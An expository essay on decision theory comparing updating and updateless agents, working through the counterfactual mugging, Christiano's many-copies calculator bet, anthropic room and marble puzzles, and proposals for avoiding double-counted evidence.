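# Whether a decision theory should freeze empirical and logical credences to avoid counting evidence twice

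## What it means to decide without updating

In standard decision theory, an agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed, then takes the action that looks best by the updated beliefs. In updateless decision theory, the agent keeps the beliefs it held before the observation and uses them to compare rules of the form "on seeing this, do that". Proponents disagree about how far to take this approach, and especially about whether the agent may still revise its beliefs by reasoning alone.

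An agent wants to know whether a certain hundred-digit number has an even number of prime factors. Let X be the statement that it does. The agent has no time to factor the number and considers X equally likely to be true or false. It enters the question into a calculator that is right 99 times in 100, and the display reads "true". Someone offers a bet that pays the agent $1 if X is true and costs it some larger sum if X is false. How large a loss should the agent risk for that dollar?

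The display could affect the agent's answer in two ways. The agent might change its belief about X and bet accordingly, or it might keep that belief fixed and carry out whatever response to "true" looked best beforehand. It is also unclear whether pressing the buttons counts as observing the world or as reasoning with outside help, since the agent could have worked out X by hand, given enough time.

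### Credences, choices and copies

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, such as the agent's credence of 0.5 in X before it touches the calculator. Updating replaces a prior credence with the prior credence conditional on what the agent has learned, a rule that philosophers call conditionalisation (Greaves and Wallace 2006, *Justifying Conditionalization*). For example, someone who rolls a die out of sight gives "six" a credence of 1/6. If they update on hearing that the result is even, they rule out the odd numbers and divide their credence equally among the other three, which raises their credence in "six" to 1/3.

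The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by the agent's credence in that result. Dollars can stand in for utility if the agent values each additional dollar equally. A ticket that pays $30 on a six is then worth $5 before the hint about the die and $10 after it.

Decision theorists disagree about which connections between an action and its results should count. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, so it treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the dependence relevant to CDT as causal "rather than merely evidential".

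EDT and CDT lead to different choices when two exact copies of an agent, in separate rooms, can each give up $1 so that the other receives $3, and each cares only about its own money. A copy that follows EDT expects the other to make the same choice, so it expects to gain $2 by paying and nothing by refusing, and it pays. A copy that follows CDT keeps the dollar because its payment cannot cause the other copy to pay. Correlated agents are agents whose choices the deciding agent expects to match its own. Exact copies are the clearest case, but anyone who reasons in a sufficiently similar way would qualify.

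Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that a computation or a proof could settle. X is such a statement, and so is any claim about the last digit of the ten-thousandth prime. Logical uncertainty fits awkwardly into probability theory, whose ordinary axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in X divides its belief between two possibilities, one of which is contradictory, and it cannot tell which. This makes no difference to the arithmetic of a single bet, for which the agent can treat X like a coin that has landed out of sight.

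### Two procedures and when they agree

Let w stand for a way the world might be, described finely enough to fix both the facts and what the agent sees. P(w) is the agent's prior credence in w, o is the observation it makes, and U(w, a) is the utility of w if the agent does a. An agent that updates chooses the a with the largest value of

Σ P(w | o) · U(w, a)

where the sum runs over all w. An agent with frozen credences keeps P as it was and chooses the a with the largest value of

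Σ P(w) · U(w, "do a on seeing o").

A frozen credence is a prior credence that the agent uses to evaluate actions and does not change in light of what it learns. The agent can still act on evidence, because it chooses a response to each observation it might make, and these responses can differ. A full set of these responses is a policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the method in two stages. The agent first finds the mapping from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility, a calculation that requires no input. When an input arrives, the agent looks up the corresponding output.

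In ordinary problems both procedures lead to the same action, and the proof is short. Split the second sum into the worlds where o occurs and the worlds where it does not. In a world with o, following the rule "do a on seeing o" simply comes to doing a, so the utility is U(w, a). In a world without o the rule never comes into play. If nothing else in such a world depends on the rule either, the utility there is the same for every a, and all these worlds together contribute a fixed amount K. By the definition of conditional credence, P(w) = P(o) · P(w | o) for each world with o. So

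Σ P(w) · U(w, "do a on seeing o") = P(o) · Σ P(w | o) · U(w, a) + K.

Multiplying every option's score by the same positive number and then adding the same constant doesn't change the order of the options, so both procedures rank the same action best.

This explains a remark in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), the forum post that founded updateless decision theory. Dai pointed out that an agent can safely ignore the possible worlds in which its response makes no difference, without setting their probabilities to zero and renormalising the rest. Setting them to zero deletes K, and renormalising divides by P(o). Neither operation affects the choice, so in ordinary problems an agent can update or not.

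The proof requires that the agent's response to o matter only in worlds where o occurs, since otherwise K would vary with a. It also requires that each world contain a single agent, who either sees o or does not, and that nobody else's choice be linked to that agent's. If a world held many correlated agents, some of whom saw o and others not, the step from P(w) to P(o) · P(w | o) would fail, and U(w, a) would have to include what all the matching agents won or lost. This is how a single display can count twice when enough copies of the agent read enough calculators. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* similarly states that the two principles yield identical policies in normal problems but may yield different ones when the payoff depends on what the agent would have done given an input it never received.

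### The calculator bet for a lone agent

Suppose only one agent exists, it has one calculator, and the offer comes only if the display reads "true". Let the possible loss be L dollars. We then have four kinds of world to consider.

| X | Display | Prior credence | Result of "accept on seeing 'true'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | "true" | 0.495 | gain of $1 |
| true | "false" | 0.005 | no bet |
| false | "false" | 0.495 | no bet |
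| false | "true" | 0.005 | loss of $L |

An agent that updates discards the two rows in which the display reads "false". The remaining rows have a total credence of 0.5, so the agent's new credence in X is 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99. Accepting the bet has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01L dollars, which reaches zero at L = 99.

An agent with frozen credences retains all four rows. The rule "accept on seeing 'true'" has an expected value of 0.495 − 0.005L dollars, which is also zero at L = 99. At every L, this is half the expected value after updating, because P(o) is 0.5 and K is zero, since no money changes hands when the display reads "false". Both calculations give break-even odds of $99 to $1, the largest loss per dollar of possible gain at which the agent still accepts.

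An agent that ignored the calculator would behave very differently. It would have to accept or refuse regardless of the display, and with a credence of 0.5 it would break even at a loss of $1. Suppose the bet is open whatever the display reads, and L is 50. Always accepting has an ex ante value (a value judged from the prior, before the observation) of −$24.50. Accepting only on "false" is worth about −$24.75, never accepting is worth nothing, and accepting only on "true" is worth about 25 cents. The agent with frozen credences therefore makes full use of the calculator by choosing a policy that varies with the display, without raising its credence in X to 0.99.

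Dai made the same point with an urn of five red and five white balls, drawn one at a time without replacement. Before each draw the agent states a probability q that the next ball is red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. Calculated from the prior, the agent's reply to a particular history h of earlier draws contributes P(h and red) · log q + P(h and white) · log(1 − q) to the expected score. This is largest when q = P(h and red) / P(h), which is the conditional credence in red given h. In Dai's sample run the stated probability starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.444 after one red ball and 0.375 after two, as it would for an agent that updated on each draw.

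### Where the procedures part: counterfactual mugging

The two procedures can recommend different actions when somebody can react to what the agent would have done. Vladimir Nesov (2009) gave the standard example in *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted on LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this literature appeared. Omega, a being that predicts people reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega is asking for the $100. To rule out easy answers, Nesov stipulated that the person knew nothing of the game before the toss, and so could not have made a binding promise, and that Omega will never return.

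An agent that updates gives heads a credence of zero once it has seen tails. Paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. An agent with frozen credences still uses its prior to compare the rules "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails". Paying on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and refusing has an expected value of $0, so this agent pays.

K in the proof is no longer constant, because the heads world contributes $5,000 to the score of "pay on tails" and nothing to the score of "refuse on tails", even though the agent never sees tails there. The tails world contributes −$50 to paying and zero to refusing, which are the updater's values halved. Any prize above $100 would make paying better ex ante. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a $10 payment and a $100 prize, so paying has an ex ante value of $45, but the structure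 is the same.

CDT and EDT, in their usual forms, both lead an agent to refuse the deal, yet an agent following either would have welcomed it if Omega had asked early enough. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an EDT agent agrees at any time before it learns how the coin fell, because it regards its own decision as evidence of what Omega predicts. A CDT agent may stop agreeing sooner. If Omega predicts by scanning the agent and running a copy, the agent agrees before the scan, because its commitment will cause the copy to comply. After the scan it refuses, even if it hasn't yet learned the result of the toss.

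The same LessWrong entry calls this kind of conflict dynamic inconsistency, meaning that an agent given an early chance to commit strictly prefers a different choice from the one it would make in the moment. As an exception, it notes that an agent that thinks it may be the copy inside Omega's prediction can have reason to pay even after updating, because its payment might be the one that earns the $10,000.

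Readers of Nesov's post immediately began arguing about the case. One asked people to imagine the other scene, in which Omega apologises that it would have paid them $10,000 if its simulation of them had not refused. Anyone in that position would wish to be someone who pays, and before the toss that scene was as likely as the actual one. Another reader replied that the chances were no longer equal, because the coin had already fallen on the losing side and there would be no second round in which a willingness to pay could be rewarded. The two readers agree on the facts and the arithmetic. They disagree about whether a choice should be based on credences from before the toss or after it, which the example cannot settle by itself.

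Someone who favors the earlier credences still has to specify which ones. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a reply from July 2009, raises the question of where the 0.5 in the calculation comes from. In Nesov's story, the person hears about the game and the result together, so they never knew the rules while giving heads a credence of one half. The prior used in the calculation is one the agent constructs, and it need not match any state of mind the agent was ever in.

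A commenter under Nesov's original post showed how much can depend on that construction. He imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused Omega. If the prior gives No-mega probability p and Omega the rest, a policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about one third. Meeting Omega does not change this, because an agent with frozen credences gives No-mega the same weight after the meeting as before. Other commenters answered that a being who rewards people who would have paid is about as likely as No-mega, so the two cancel out. They may well be right, but this is a claim about the prior that an agent that updates would not need to make.

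A related case replaces the coin with two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind, and is otherwise empty. An agent that sees the million and updates takes both boxes, since that adds $1,000. An agent that evaluates its response ex ante takes only the million, because a policy of taking both would probably have left that box empty. The critical review *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes as rational, while granting that almost everyone who takes one leaves with $1 million and most of those who take both leave with $1,000. The disagreement is about whether such results measure rationality.

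The procedures can also diverge without a predictor if the agent forgets. In the problem of the absent-minded driver, a motorist passes two intersections that look the same and cannot remember at either whether he has already passed the other. Whatever he decides to do "at an intersection" is therefore his policy for both. Economists knew about the conflict between deciding early and deciding late before anyone on LessWrong wrote about Omega. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) argued that imperfect recall raises questions that are immaterial for an agent with a perfect memory, such as whether the agent decides at a planning stage or only at the moment of action. Battigalli (1997) restates one of their points: the plan that is best ex ante need not be time consistent, even though the decision maker's preferences over outcomes never change.

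AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, gives a single account of the forgetful driver and the mugging. The usual method of updating a prior to a posterior and then maximising expected utility is adequate for a single player who remembers what happened and faces only chance. It fails when the player may return to the same state of information without knowing it, or when the world contains mechanisms that react to the player's strategy before the player has acted. In both situations, AlephNeil recommends choosing the strategy with the highest unconditional expected utility.

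### The origin of updateless decision theory

Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's puzzle to 19 March 2009 and Dai's post to 13 August 2009. The original text of Dai's post does not contain the phrase "updateless decision theory", which came into use later. Arbital credits Dai and Nesov jointly with inventing the theory, while LessWrong credits Dai alone. Both accounts are defensible because Nesov supplied the problem and Dai supplied the first worked-out algorithm for dealing with it.

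These ideas had forerunners. The timeline lists a 2006 email that Dai later described as an early form of the theory, and mentions the philosopher David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated choosing whole policies. A commenter on Nesov's post found a version of the mugging in the work of Joshua Von Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007.

In the post, Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm, S, that has access to its own source code. S receives a string of data containing all its memories and sensory input, and must return an output. Dai models the universe as a program that calls S as a subroutine, and uncertainty about the universe as a probability distribution over many such programs. S works out how the programs would run for each output it might return, then returns the output with the best expected result across all of them, without ruling out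 any program because of the input it received. The mugging can then be written as a few lines of code. If the coin lands one way, the program calls S with a request for $100. If it lands the other way, the program runs a predictor that computes what S returns when asked, and adds $10,000 to the balance if the answer is "give $100". S's output affects both branches, so S pays.

This first version, now called UDT 1.0, settles one response at a time. Demski and colleagues write it as choosing, on seeing o, the action a that maximises

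E(u | π(o) = a)

where u is utility, π is the agent's own policy and E is an expectation taken with the prior. An EDT agent would condition on a and on o as well. UDT 1.0 is therefore EDT with the observation left out of the condition, and the connection between an agent's choice and Omega's prediction enters in the evidential way, through what the choice indicates.

Choosing responses singly has a weakness, which LessWrong illustrates with another coin. The agent sees how the coin has landed and picks either $10 or $20. Someone simulates what it would have picked had the coin landed the other way, and if the two picks differ, the agent receives nothing. A UDT 1.0 agent that expects its counterpart to pick $10 will pick $10 too, and both may be stuck there. In February 2010 Dai published a repair, UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses the whole policy at once:

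E(u | π = the policy under consideration)

This kind of agent always ends up with $20. The mugging and the lone agent's calculator bet have the same outcome in both versions, because only one response matters in each case.

To work out how a program would run, S has to reason about mathematics, which no real agent can do without error or limit. Dai called the treatment of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and provisionally assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine", whose workings he left unspecified, that supplies beliefs about the likely consequences of each output. His scheme therefore specifies what happens to the agent's credences about which world it inhabits, but not whether its credences about mathematics may change while it thinks. The agent would have to settle that question if a mugger staked the $10,000 on a distant digit of π instead of a coin.

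## How one observation comes to be counted twice

A lone agent with one calculator breaks even at $99 to $1 whether it updates or not. Paul Christiano pointed out on LessWrong that updating and not updating give different results when the universe holds many copies of the agent, each with its own calculator. An agent that updates and then chooses by EDT will accept a bet that loses money on average for the copies as a group.

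### The calculator bet with many copies

Christiano supposes that an enormous number N of copies of the agent, each with a prior credence of 0.5 in X, face exactly the same decision. Their calculators err independently, so 99 in 100 of them show the right answer. The agent's values are impartial, so it cares about how many dollars the copies earn in total and not about which copies earn them. It treats its uncertainty about X like uncertainty about any other fact, and it updates before it decides.

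The agent's display reads "true", and someone offers it a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if X is false. The agent expects every other copy whose display reads "true" to choose as it does. If X is true, there are 0.99N such copies, and by accepting they earn 0.99N dollars between them. If X is false, there are only 0.01N, and by accepting they lose 0.01N × $1,000, or 10N dollars. The agent's credence in X is now 0.99, so it values accepting at

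0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 10N ≈ 0.88N

dollars. Refusing is worth nothing, so it accepts. An agent with frozen credences works with the same two totals but gives each a weight of one half:

0.5 × 0.99N − 0.5 × 10N = −4.505N.

It refuses.

Replacing the $1,000 with an unknown loss L gives the break-even odds. The agent that updates is indifferent when 0.99 × 0.99N = 0.01 × 0.01N × L, so L is 9,801, or 99 squared. The agent with frozen credences is indifferent at L = 99. A lone bettor would need a credence of about 0.9999 in X to accept odds of 9,801 to 1, but each agent's only evidence is a calculator that errs once in a hundred uses.

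The display affected the calculation in two places. It raised the agent's credence in X from 0.5 to 0.99, and it determined which copies' winnings the agent added up. There are 99 times as many of these copies if X is true. Christiano thinks an EDT agent with impartial values cannot avoid the second step, because its choice is correlated with the choices of all those copies. He therefore drops the update to the agent's credence, which is one of several possible remedies.

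The second step depends on the agent's values. An agent that updates but cares only about its own money expects 0.99 − 0.01L dollars from accepting, so it accepts odds only up to 99 to 1, however many copies exist. Anthony DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, finds it odd that an objection to a way of forming beliefs should depend on whether the believer is selfish.

He also asks what makes 99 to 1 the correct answer. One reply is to tally the bets. Suppose the copies face a long series of such statements, half of them true, and always accept on reading "true". They win 99 in 100 of their bets, so a credence of 0.99 accurately describes the typical bettor's position. But the average bet gains $0.99 and loses $10, for a net loss of $9.01. The agent overlooks this loss because it gives extra weight to the rounds in which many copies win together, even though the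 size of that group has already raised its credence. DiGiovanni disagrees with the ex ante standard itself, so he could accept every figure here and still deny that an agent who has seen the display should care about an average that includes rounds it now considers unlikely.

### A formula for the odds

Let n be the number of correlated bettors, that is, the agents who accept if this one does, including the agent itself. Each wins $1 if X is true and loses L dollars if it is false. Judged from the prior, accepting is worth

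P(X) · E[n | X] − P(not X) · E[n | not X] · L

where E[n | X] is the expected number of bettors if X is true. Setting this to zero gives the break-even odds:

P(X) · E[n | X] / (P(not X) · E[n | not X]).

For the calculator bet this is (0.5 × 0.99N) / (0.5 × 0.01N) = 99. The display's reliability appears only in the counts. An agent that has updated on an observation o uses the same formula with every term conditional on o:

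P(X | o) · E[n | X, o] / (P(not X | o) · E[n | not X, o]).

When the credences change, the answer changes too unless the counts change to offset them. In Christiano's universe the counts stay the same, because the agent already knew that 0.99N displays would read "true" if X were true, and it learns nothing more about that number by seeing that its own display is one of them. The ratio of the credences rises from 1 to 99 with no offsetting change in the counts, so the odds are 99 times too high.

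For a lone agent, the expected number of bettors does change after it looks. Beforehand, the number is 0.99 if X is true and 0.01 if X is false, because the agent bets only if it reads "true". Once it has read "true", there is one bettor whether or not X is true. The factor of 99 is now in the agent's credences instead of the number of bettors, so the agent uses the evidence once.

Between these extremes, suppose there are N copies and the agent updates on its own display. It counts itself as a bettor for certain, and each of the other N − 1 copies with probability 0.99 if X is true and 0.01 if X is false. Its break-even odds are then

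99 × [1 + 0.99(N − 1)] / [1 + 0.01(N − 1)].

| Number of copies | Break-even loss from the prior | Break-even loss after updating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99 | $99 |
| 2 | $99 | $195 |
| 10 | $99 | $900 |
| 100 | $99 | $4,926 |
| 1,000 | $99 | $8,918 |
| no limit | $99 | $9,801 |

A single extra copy nearly doubles the loss that the updating agent will risk.

There is a more compact way to write the error. Suppose the number of agents is fixed at N and each is as likely as any other to be among the n who read "true". If n of them do, the chance that this particular agent is one of them is n/N. Updating multiplies the prior credence of each possibility by n/N, and adding up the winnings multiplies it by n again. The updating agent's break-even odds are therefore

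P(X) · E[n² | X] / (P(not X) · E[n² | not X]),

with n² where the correct formula has n.

Updating is harmless when n can take only one value apart from zero, because n² is then a fixed multiple of n, the multiple cancels, and the two formulas agree. This holds for a lone agent, where n is either 0 or 1, and for N copies who all read the same display, where n is either 0 or N. The double count therefore requires copies that can receive different evidence. A commenter on Christiano's post raised a related concern, that the division into 0.99N and 0.01N depends on the kind of multiverse and on the source of the calculator's errors. If a fault would affect every copy's calculator at once, updating and freezing would both give 99 to 1, even with a trillion copies.

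### Which copies belong in the sum

Another commenter defended the bet, arguing that the number of copies that bet along with the agent is a further effect of its decision, so an agent that takes this number into account is calculating correctly and not using the evidence again. The commenter compared Christiano's case with one in which every copy bets on whatever answer its own display shows, winning $10 if the display is right and losing $1,000 if it is wrong. With 1,000 copies, 990 win a total of $9,900 and the other 10 lose a total of $10,000, whether X is true or false. The group therefore loses $100 overall and should not bet.

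If only the copies that read "true" bet, there are 990 winners and no losers when X is true, and 10 losers and no winners when X is false. The commenter counted this as a real improvement because there are no longer any losers when X is true, and the agent now thinks X is very probably true.

However, the case where X is false no longer has any winners, and its total loss at the stated stakes is $10,000, not the commenter's $10. With a prior of 0.5 for each case, the bet is worth 0.5 × $9,900 − 0.5 × $10,000, or −$50. On average, half as many copies bet as before and the group loses half as much, so the expected loss per bet is unchanged. The bet improves only if the agent weights the two totals by 0.99 and 0.01, and the dispute is over whether it may do so.

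A commenter in the same thread sympathised with this defence but drew a more useful lesson from it, suggesting that the trouble comes from ignoring the copies that read "false". Since the prior in X is 0.5, those copies have the same reason to bet against X that the agent has to bet on it. An agent that cares about all its copies and can predict what these ones will do ought to include them in its calculation. If it does, accepting is worth 0.99N − 0.01N · L whether X is true or false. The credence in X then makes no difference, so an agent that updates breaks even at 99 to 1, like one that does not.

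So the harm done by updating depends on whose choices the agent thinks its own choice determines. The agent will bet up to $99 if it counts only itself, and up to $9,801 if it counts everyone who read "true". If it also counts those who read "false" and bet accordingly, its limit returns to $99.

EDT does not determine how wide this group is. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, relies on a fairly broad view, on which a choice can be evidence about choices made with different but symmetric information. This view would include copies that read "false". Including them helps avoid the double count only if they are also offered a bet. If the bookmaker visits only the copies that read "true", the others add nothing to the sum, and the updating agent's odds stay at 9,801 to 1. A wide group can even create a double count that a narrow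 one would avoid, as in the case of two provable statements.

### Green rooms and marbles

People on LessWrong knew of the conflict before Christiano's calculator example, in a form that looked like a puzzle about anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists, or exists in a particular place, as an observer. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky described an experimenter who consults a binary digit of π that the subject has never looked up. If the digit has the value that counts as heads, the experimenter makes 18 copies of the subject in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it has the value that counts as tails, the experimenter makes 2 copies in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. A copy that wakes in a green room and updates on this has a credence of 0.9 in heads.

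The experimenter now asks all the copies in green rooms whether to pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The exchange goes ahead only if they all agree, and the copies care about one another's money. On heads the group gains $18 and loses $6, for a total of $12. On tails it gains $2 and loses $54, for a total of −$52. A copy that has updated values agreement at

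0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60

and says yes. Before the experiment, the subject would have valued the same policy at

0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20

and would have wanted every copy to refuse.

Yudkowsky first suspected that the conflict arose because the number of copies who gained a dollar varied. He then changed the stakes to paperclips, for an agent that cares only about having as many paperclips as possible. If the copies in green rooms agree, the experimenter makes one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. The expected value of agreeing is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 paperclips after updating, but 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 from the prior. The two calculations still conflict, even though no copy gains anything and the stake no longer grows with the number of copies.

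Updating counts the evidence once here, when it should not be counted at all, so this is not strictly double counting. Some copies wake in green rooms whatever the digit is, and their joint answer decides whether the bet is taken, so the colour of the room should not influence the bet. In the calculator bet, the display should be counted once, through the number of winners, but updating counts it twice. Updating adds one count too many in both problems because the group's possible winnings and losses do not depend on which of its members made the observation.

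LessWrong user Psy-Kosh replied that the problem also arises without copies, for twenty ordinary people drawing marbles from a bucket. *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* presents it in this form. One of two urns is chosen at random. The first holds 18 green balls and 2 red, and the second holds 2 green and 18 red. Each person takes a ball without showing it to the others. If everyone with a green ball accepts the bet, the group wins $1 for each green ball and loses $3 for each red one, so the totals are again $12 for the first urn and −$52 for the second. Twenty people take part whichever urn is chosen, and each of them knows who they are.

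Psy-Kosh concluded that if Yudkowsky's example was an argument against anthropic updating, it was an argument against Bayesian updating in general. Yudkowsky agreed that the problems looked equivalent, and added that someone who draws a green marble should assign a credence of 0.9 to the mostly green bucket. That credence seems right, but a group whose members all act on it in the obvious way loses $20 a game on average.

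### Ten people and a donation

*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* states a still simpler version. Ten people who all want to help children in Africa go to separate rooms, and an organiser tosses a coin. If it lands heads, one of them at random becomes a "decider", and if it lands tails, nine do. The organiser tells each person privately whether they are a decider, asks the deciders to say "yea" or "nay", and makes a donation to charity that depends on their answers. If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing.

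| Coin | All deciders say "yea" | All deciders say "nay" |
|---|---|---|
| heads, one decider | $100 | $700 |
| tails, nine deciders | $1,000 | $700 |

If the ten people plan together beforehand, "yea" is worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550 and "nay" is worth $700, so they should all promise to say "nay". Each then goes to a room, and some learn that they are deciders. That news is nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so a decider's credence in tails rises to 0.9. "Yea" now appears to be worth 0.1 × $100 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $910, while "nay" is still worth $700, so a decider who updates this way has a reason to break the promise.

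The post's challenge was to find the error in the second calculation, and observing that updateless decision theory favours the first did not count as an answer. According to one reply, once people know their roles, nine of the ten will guess the coin correctly, whichever way it fell. On tails, the person who guesses wrong is the one who was not chosen, and that mistake does no harm. On heads, which comes up half the time, the person who guesses wrong is the sole decider, whose misleading evidence makes them nearly sure of tails and who alone decides what happens to the whole donation.

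According to another reply, something was being double-counted. On tails, nine people each treat the full $1,000 as the result of their own answer, although all nine answers are needed to secure it. A decider who takes credit for a ninth of the money on tails and all of it on heads values "yea" at $110 and "nay" at $140. These figures have the same ratio as $550 and $700, so dividing the credit exactly cancels the effect of updating.

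Several replies objected that a decider cannot just assume that the others will say the same thing. Let p be the probability that any other deciders all say "yea" if this one does, and q the probability that they all say "nay" if this one does. After updating, "yea" is worth 10 + 900p dollars and "nay" is worth 70 + 630q dollars, correcting a small arithmetic slip in one reply. For an EDT agent that expects the others to match it, p and q are both 1, which gives $910 and $700 as before.

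A CDT agent takes the others' answers as given. If it is sure that they will say "yea", then p is 1 and q is 0, and it prefers "yea" by $910 to $70. If it is sure that they will say "nay", it prefers "nay" by $700 to $10. A group of such agents could settle on either answer, and once all of them expect "yea", no single agent can improve the outcome by saying "nay". This is a coordination problem, and updating does not cause it. A CDT agent's answer has effects only if the agent is a decider, so it would make the same choice if it evaluated its own response from the prior and held the others' responses fixed.

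Updating leads to double counting when the agent treats its choice as settling the choices of others who share its evidence. EDT can lead an agent to do this, but so can other theories. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, for instance, has an agent choose as if it controlled the output of every sufficiently similar decision process. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that the problem arises for any theory that updates and then considers the logical consequences of a choice for all the agent's copies, and asked why the post had singled out EDT. A CDT agent in the calculator bet counts only the dollar it can win itself, so after updating it accepts odds only up to 99 to 1.

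Work on games with forgetful players reflects this difference. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) pairs CDT with "generalized thirding", which gives a possibility more credence the more often the agent would face its present situation in it. It pairs EDT with "generalized double halving", which does not add credence for repetitions. The repetitions enter CDT's calculation through the credences and EDT's through the consequences of the choice.

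The mistake might not require an agent that calculates expected utilities. A further comment on Christiano's post considered reinforcement learning, in which a program becomes more likely to repeat actions that rewards have followed. Imagine many identical learners that explore in step and all receive a reward proportional to the group's total earnings. In each round, only the learners that read "true" or only those that read "false" can bet on their display. When the bet wins, 99 per cent of the learners have just accepted it and receive the reward for doing so. When it loses, only 1 per cent have accepted it and receive the penalty. The number of learners affects both the size of each reward and how many receive it, which gives n² again. The learners would therefore learn to accept losses of up to $9,801 per dollar of possible gain. The commenter reasoned this out from the set-up and did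 not report training any learners.

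## Ways to remove the second count

An EDT agent can stop counting its display twice in the calculator bet by giving up either the update or the sum over correlated bettors. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* recommends keeping both, but notes that some people respond by rejecting EDT and others by rejecting update rules that depend on how many observers a hypothesis contains. Another proposal keeps EDT and adds an update so weak that it doesn't change the odds.

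### Dropping the update

Christiano proposes that an EDT agent not update on its observations. He accepts that the agent needs some credences to start from, and that principles such as a preference for simple hypotheses help determine them, but he sees no good argument for conditioning them on what the agent has observed. For each choice, the agent should use its prior to work out how much utility to expect if agents with its nature and observations choose that way. In the calculator bet, this keeps the agent's limit at $99.

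People often use "belief" to mean the odds at which someone would bet, and in that sense the agent does come to believe X with a credence of 0.99, because it will risk $99 to win $1. But the 0.99 is an output of the EDT calculation, and an agent that uses it as a starting point for the same calculation counts the evidence from the display twice. Christiano similarly thinks that an EDT agent may find it useful to describe its good decisions in terms of causes or updating, but that EDT requires neither as an input.

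Some standard arguments for updating count the observers across possible worlds who would have made the observation, and others are Dutch book arguments about the odds an agent should accept before and after learning something. Christiano replies that both kinds constrain how an agent should bet, or perhaps what it should expect to see next. They don't establish how much weight X should have in an impartial sum over everyone's winnings.

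One might hope to avoid bets altogether by scoring credences for accuracy. The Brier score penalises a credence c in X by (1 − c)² if X is true and by c² if X is false. Suppose every copy that reads "true" adopts the same c. The expected total penalty is

0.5 × 0.99N(1 − c)² + 0.5 × 0.01N · c²

which is smallest at c = 0.99. The expected penalty for the average reader of "true", in a universe large enough to contain some whether or not X is true, is 0.5(1 − c)² + 0.5c², which is smallest at c = 0.5. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, finds the same split in a related problem, and argues that followers of CDT and EDT should measure expected inaccuracy differently. Accuracy therefore supports 0.99 only if the score counts every copy that reads "true". An EDT agent that takes this 0.99 and then adds up the copies' winnings has counted them again, so the argument from accuracy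 gives Christiano's opponents less than it seems to.

He also thinks that choosing whether to update is sometimes a choice about whom to care for. Suppose someone splits into two copies, A and B, who will live in separate but otherwise identical worlds. Each has a button. If A presses, A loses $1 and B gains $2. If B presses, nothing happens. An EDT agent that cares only about its own money and doesn't yet know which copy it is expects to gain 0.5 × (−$1) + 0.5 × $2 = $0.50 from pressing, so it presses.

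Once each copy sees its letter, A refuses to press if it updates and remains selfish, because pressing would only cost it $1. If it keeps its earlier credences, it presses, because the response "press on seeing 'A'" is still worth 50 cents. It would also press if it updated but valued B's dollars as much as its own, because together they gain $1. For Christiano, then, being updateless here means caring about copies of oneself that have made different observations. Any two agents could gain by promising to value each other's welfare, but these two are unusually well placed to do so because they begin as the same agent and can easily see what a fair agreement would be.

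Christiano is less confident in this part of his case than in the part about double-counting. If only one of the copies exists, a selfless agent that reads "A" would destroy a dollar in the real world so that a copy in an unreal one could have two. He attributes this difficulty to the word "exist". If B's money depends on what A decides, something must be carrying out A's reasoning, and it is hard to say in what sense A doesn't exist.

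A commenter on his post asked separately whether you would help a recent copy of yourself that has had one experience you haven't, and whether you would help a version of yourself that, on the ordinary view, doesn't exist. The commenter thought it reasonable to answer yes to both, and possibly sensible for a selfish agent to answer no to both, but suspected that anyone who answered yes to one and no to the other was confused about existence or personal identity. That suspicion seems hasty, because a person who helps real copies but not imaginary ones is drawing the same line that most people draw between real strangers and fictional ones.

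The calculator bet does not depend on this dispute, since all N copies exist. Another commenter had objected that Christiano's agent could not be following EDT, because EDT requires each outcome to have a definite utility and the agent's utility was spread over several possible worlds. A reader answered that the copies live on different planets of a single large universe, so their total winnings are part of one outcome. The double-counting argument thus supports freezing credences when the correlated agents are real. To pay Omega in the counterfactual mugging, an agent must also let outcomes that it knows did not happen influence its choice.

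### Counting only what the choice causes

An agent can instead keep the update and follow CDT, which leaves the winnings of correlated agents out of the sum no matter how much the agent cares about them.

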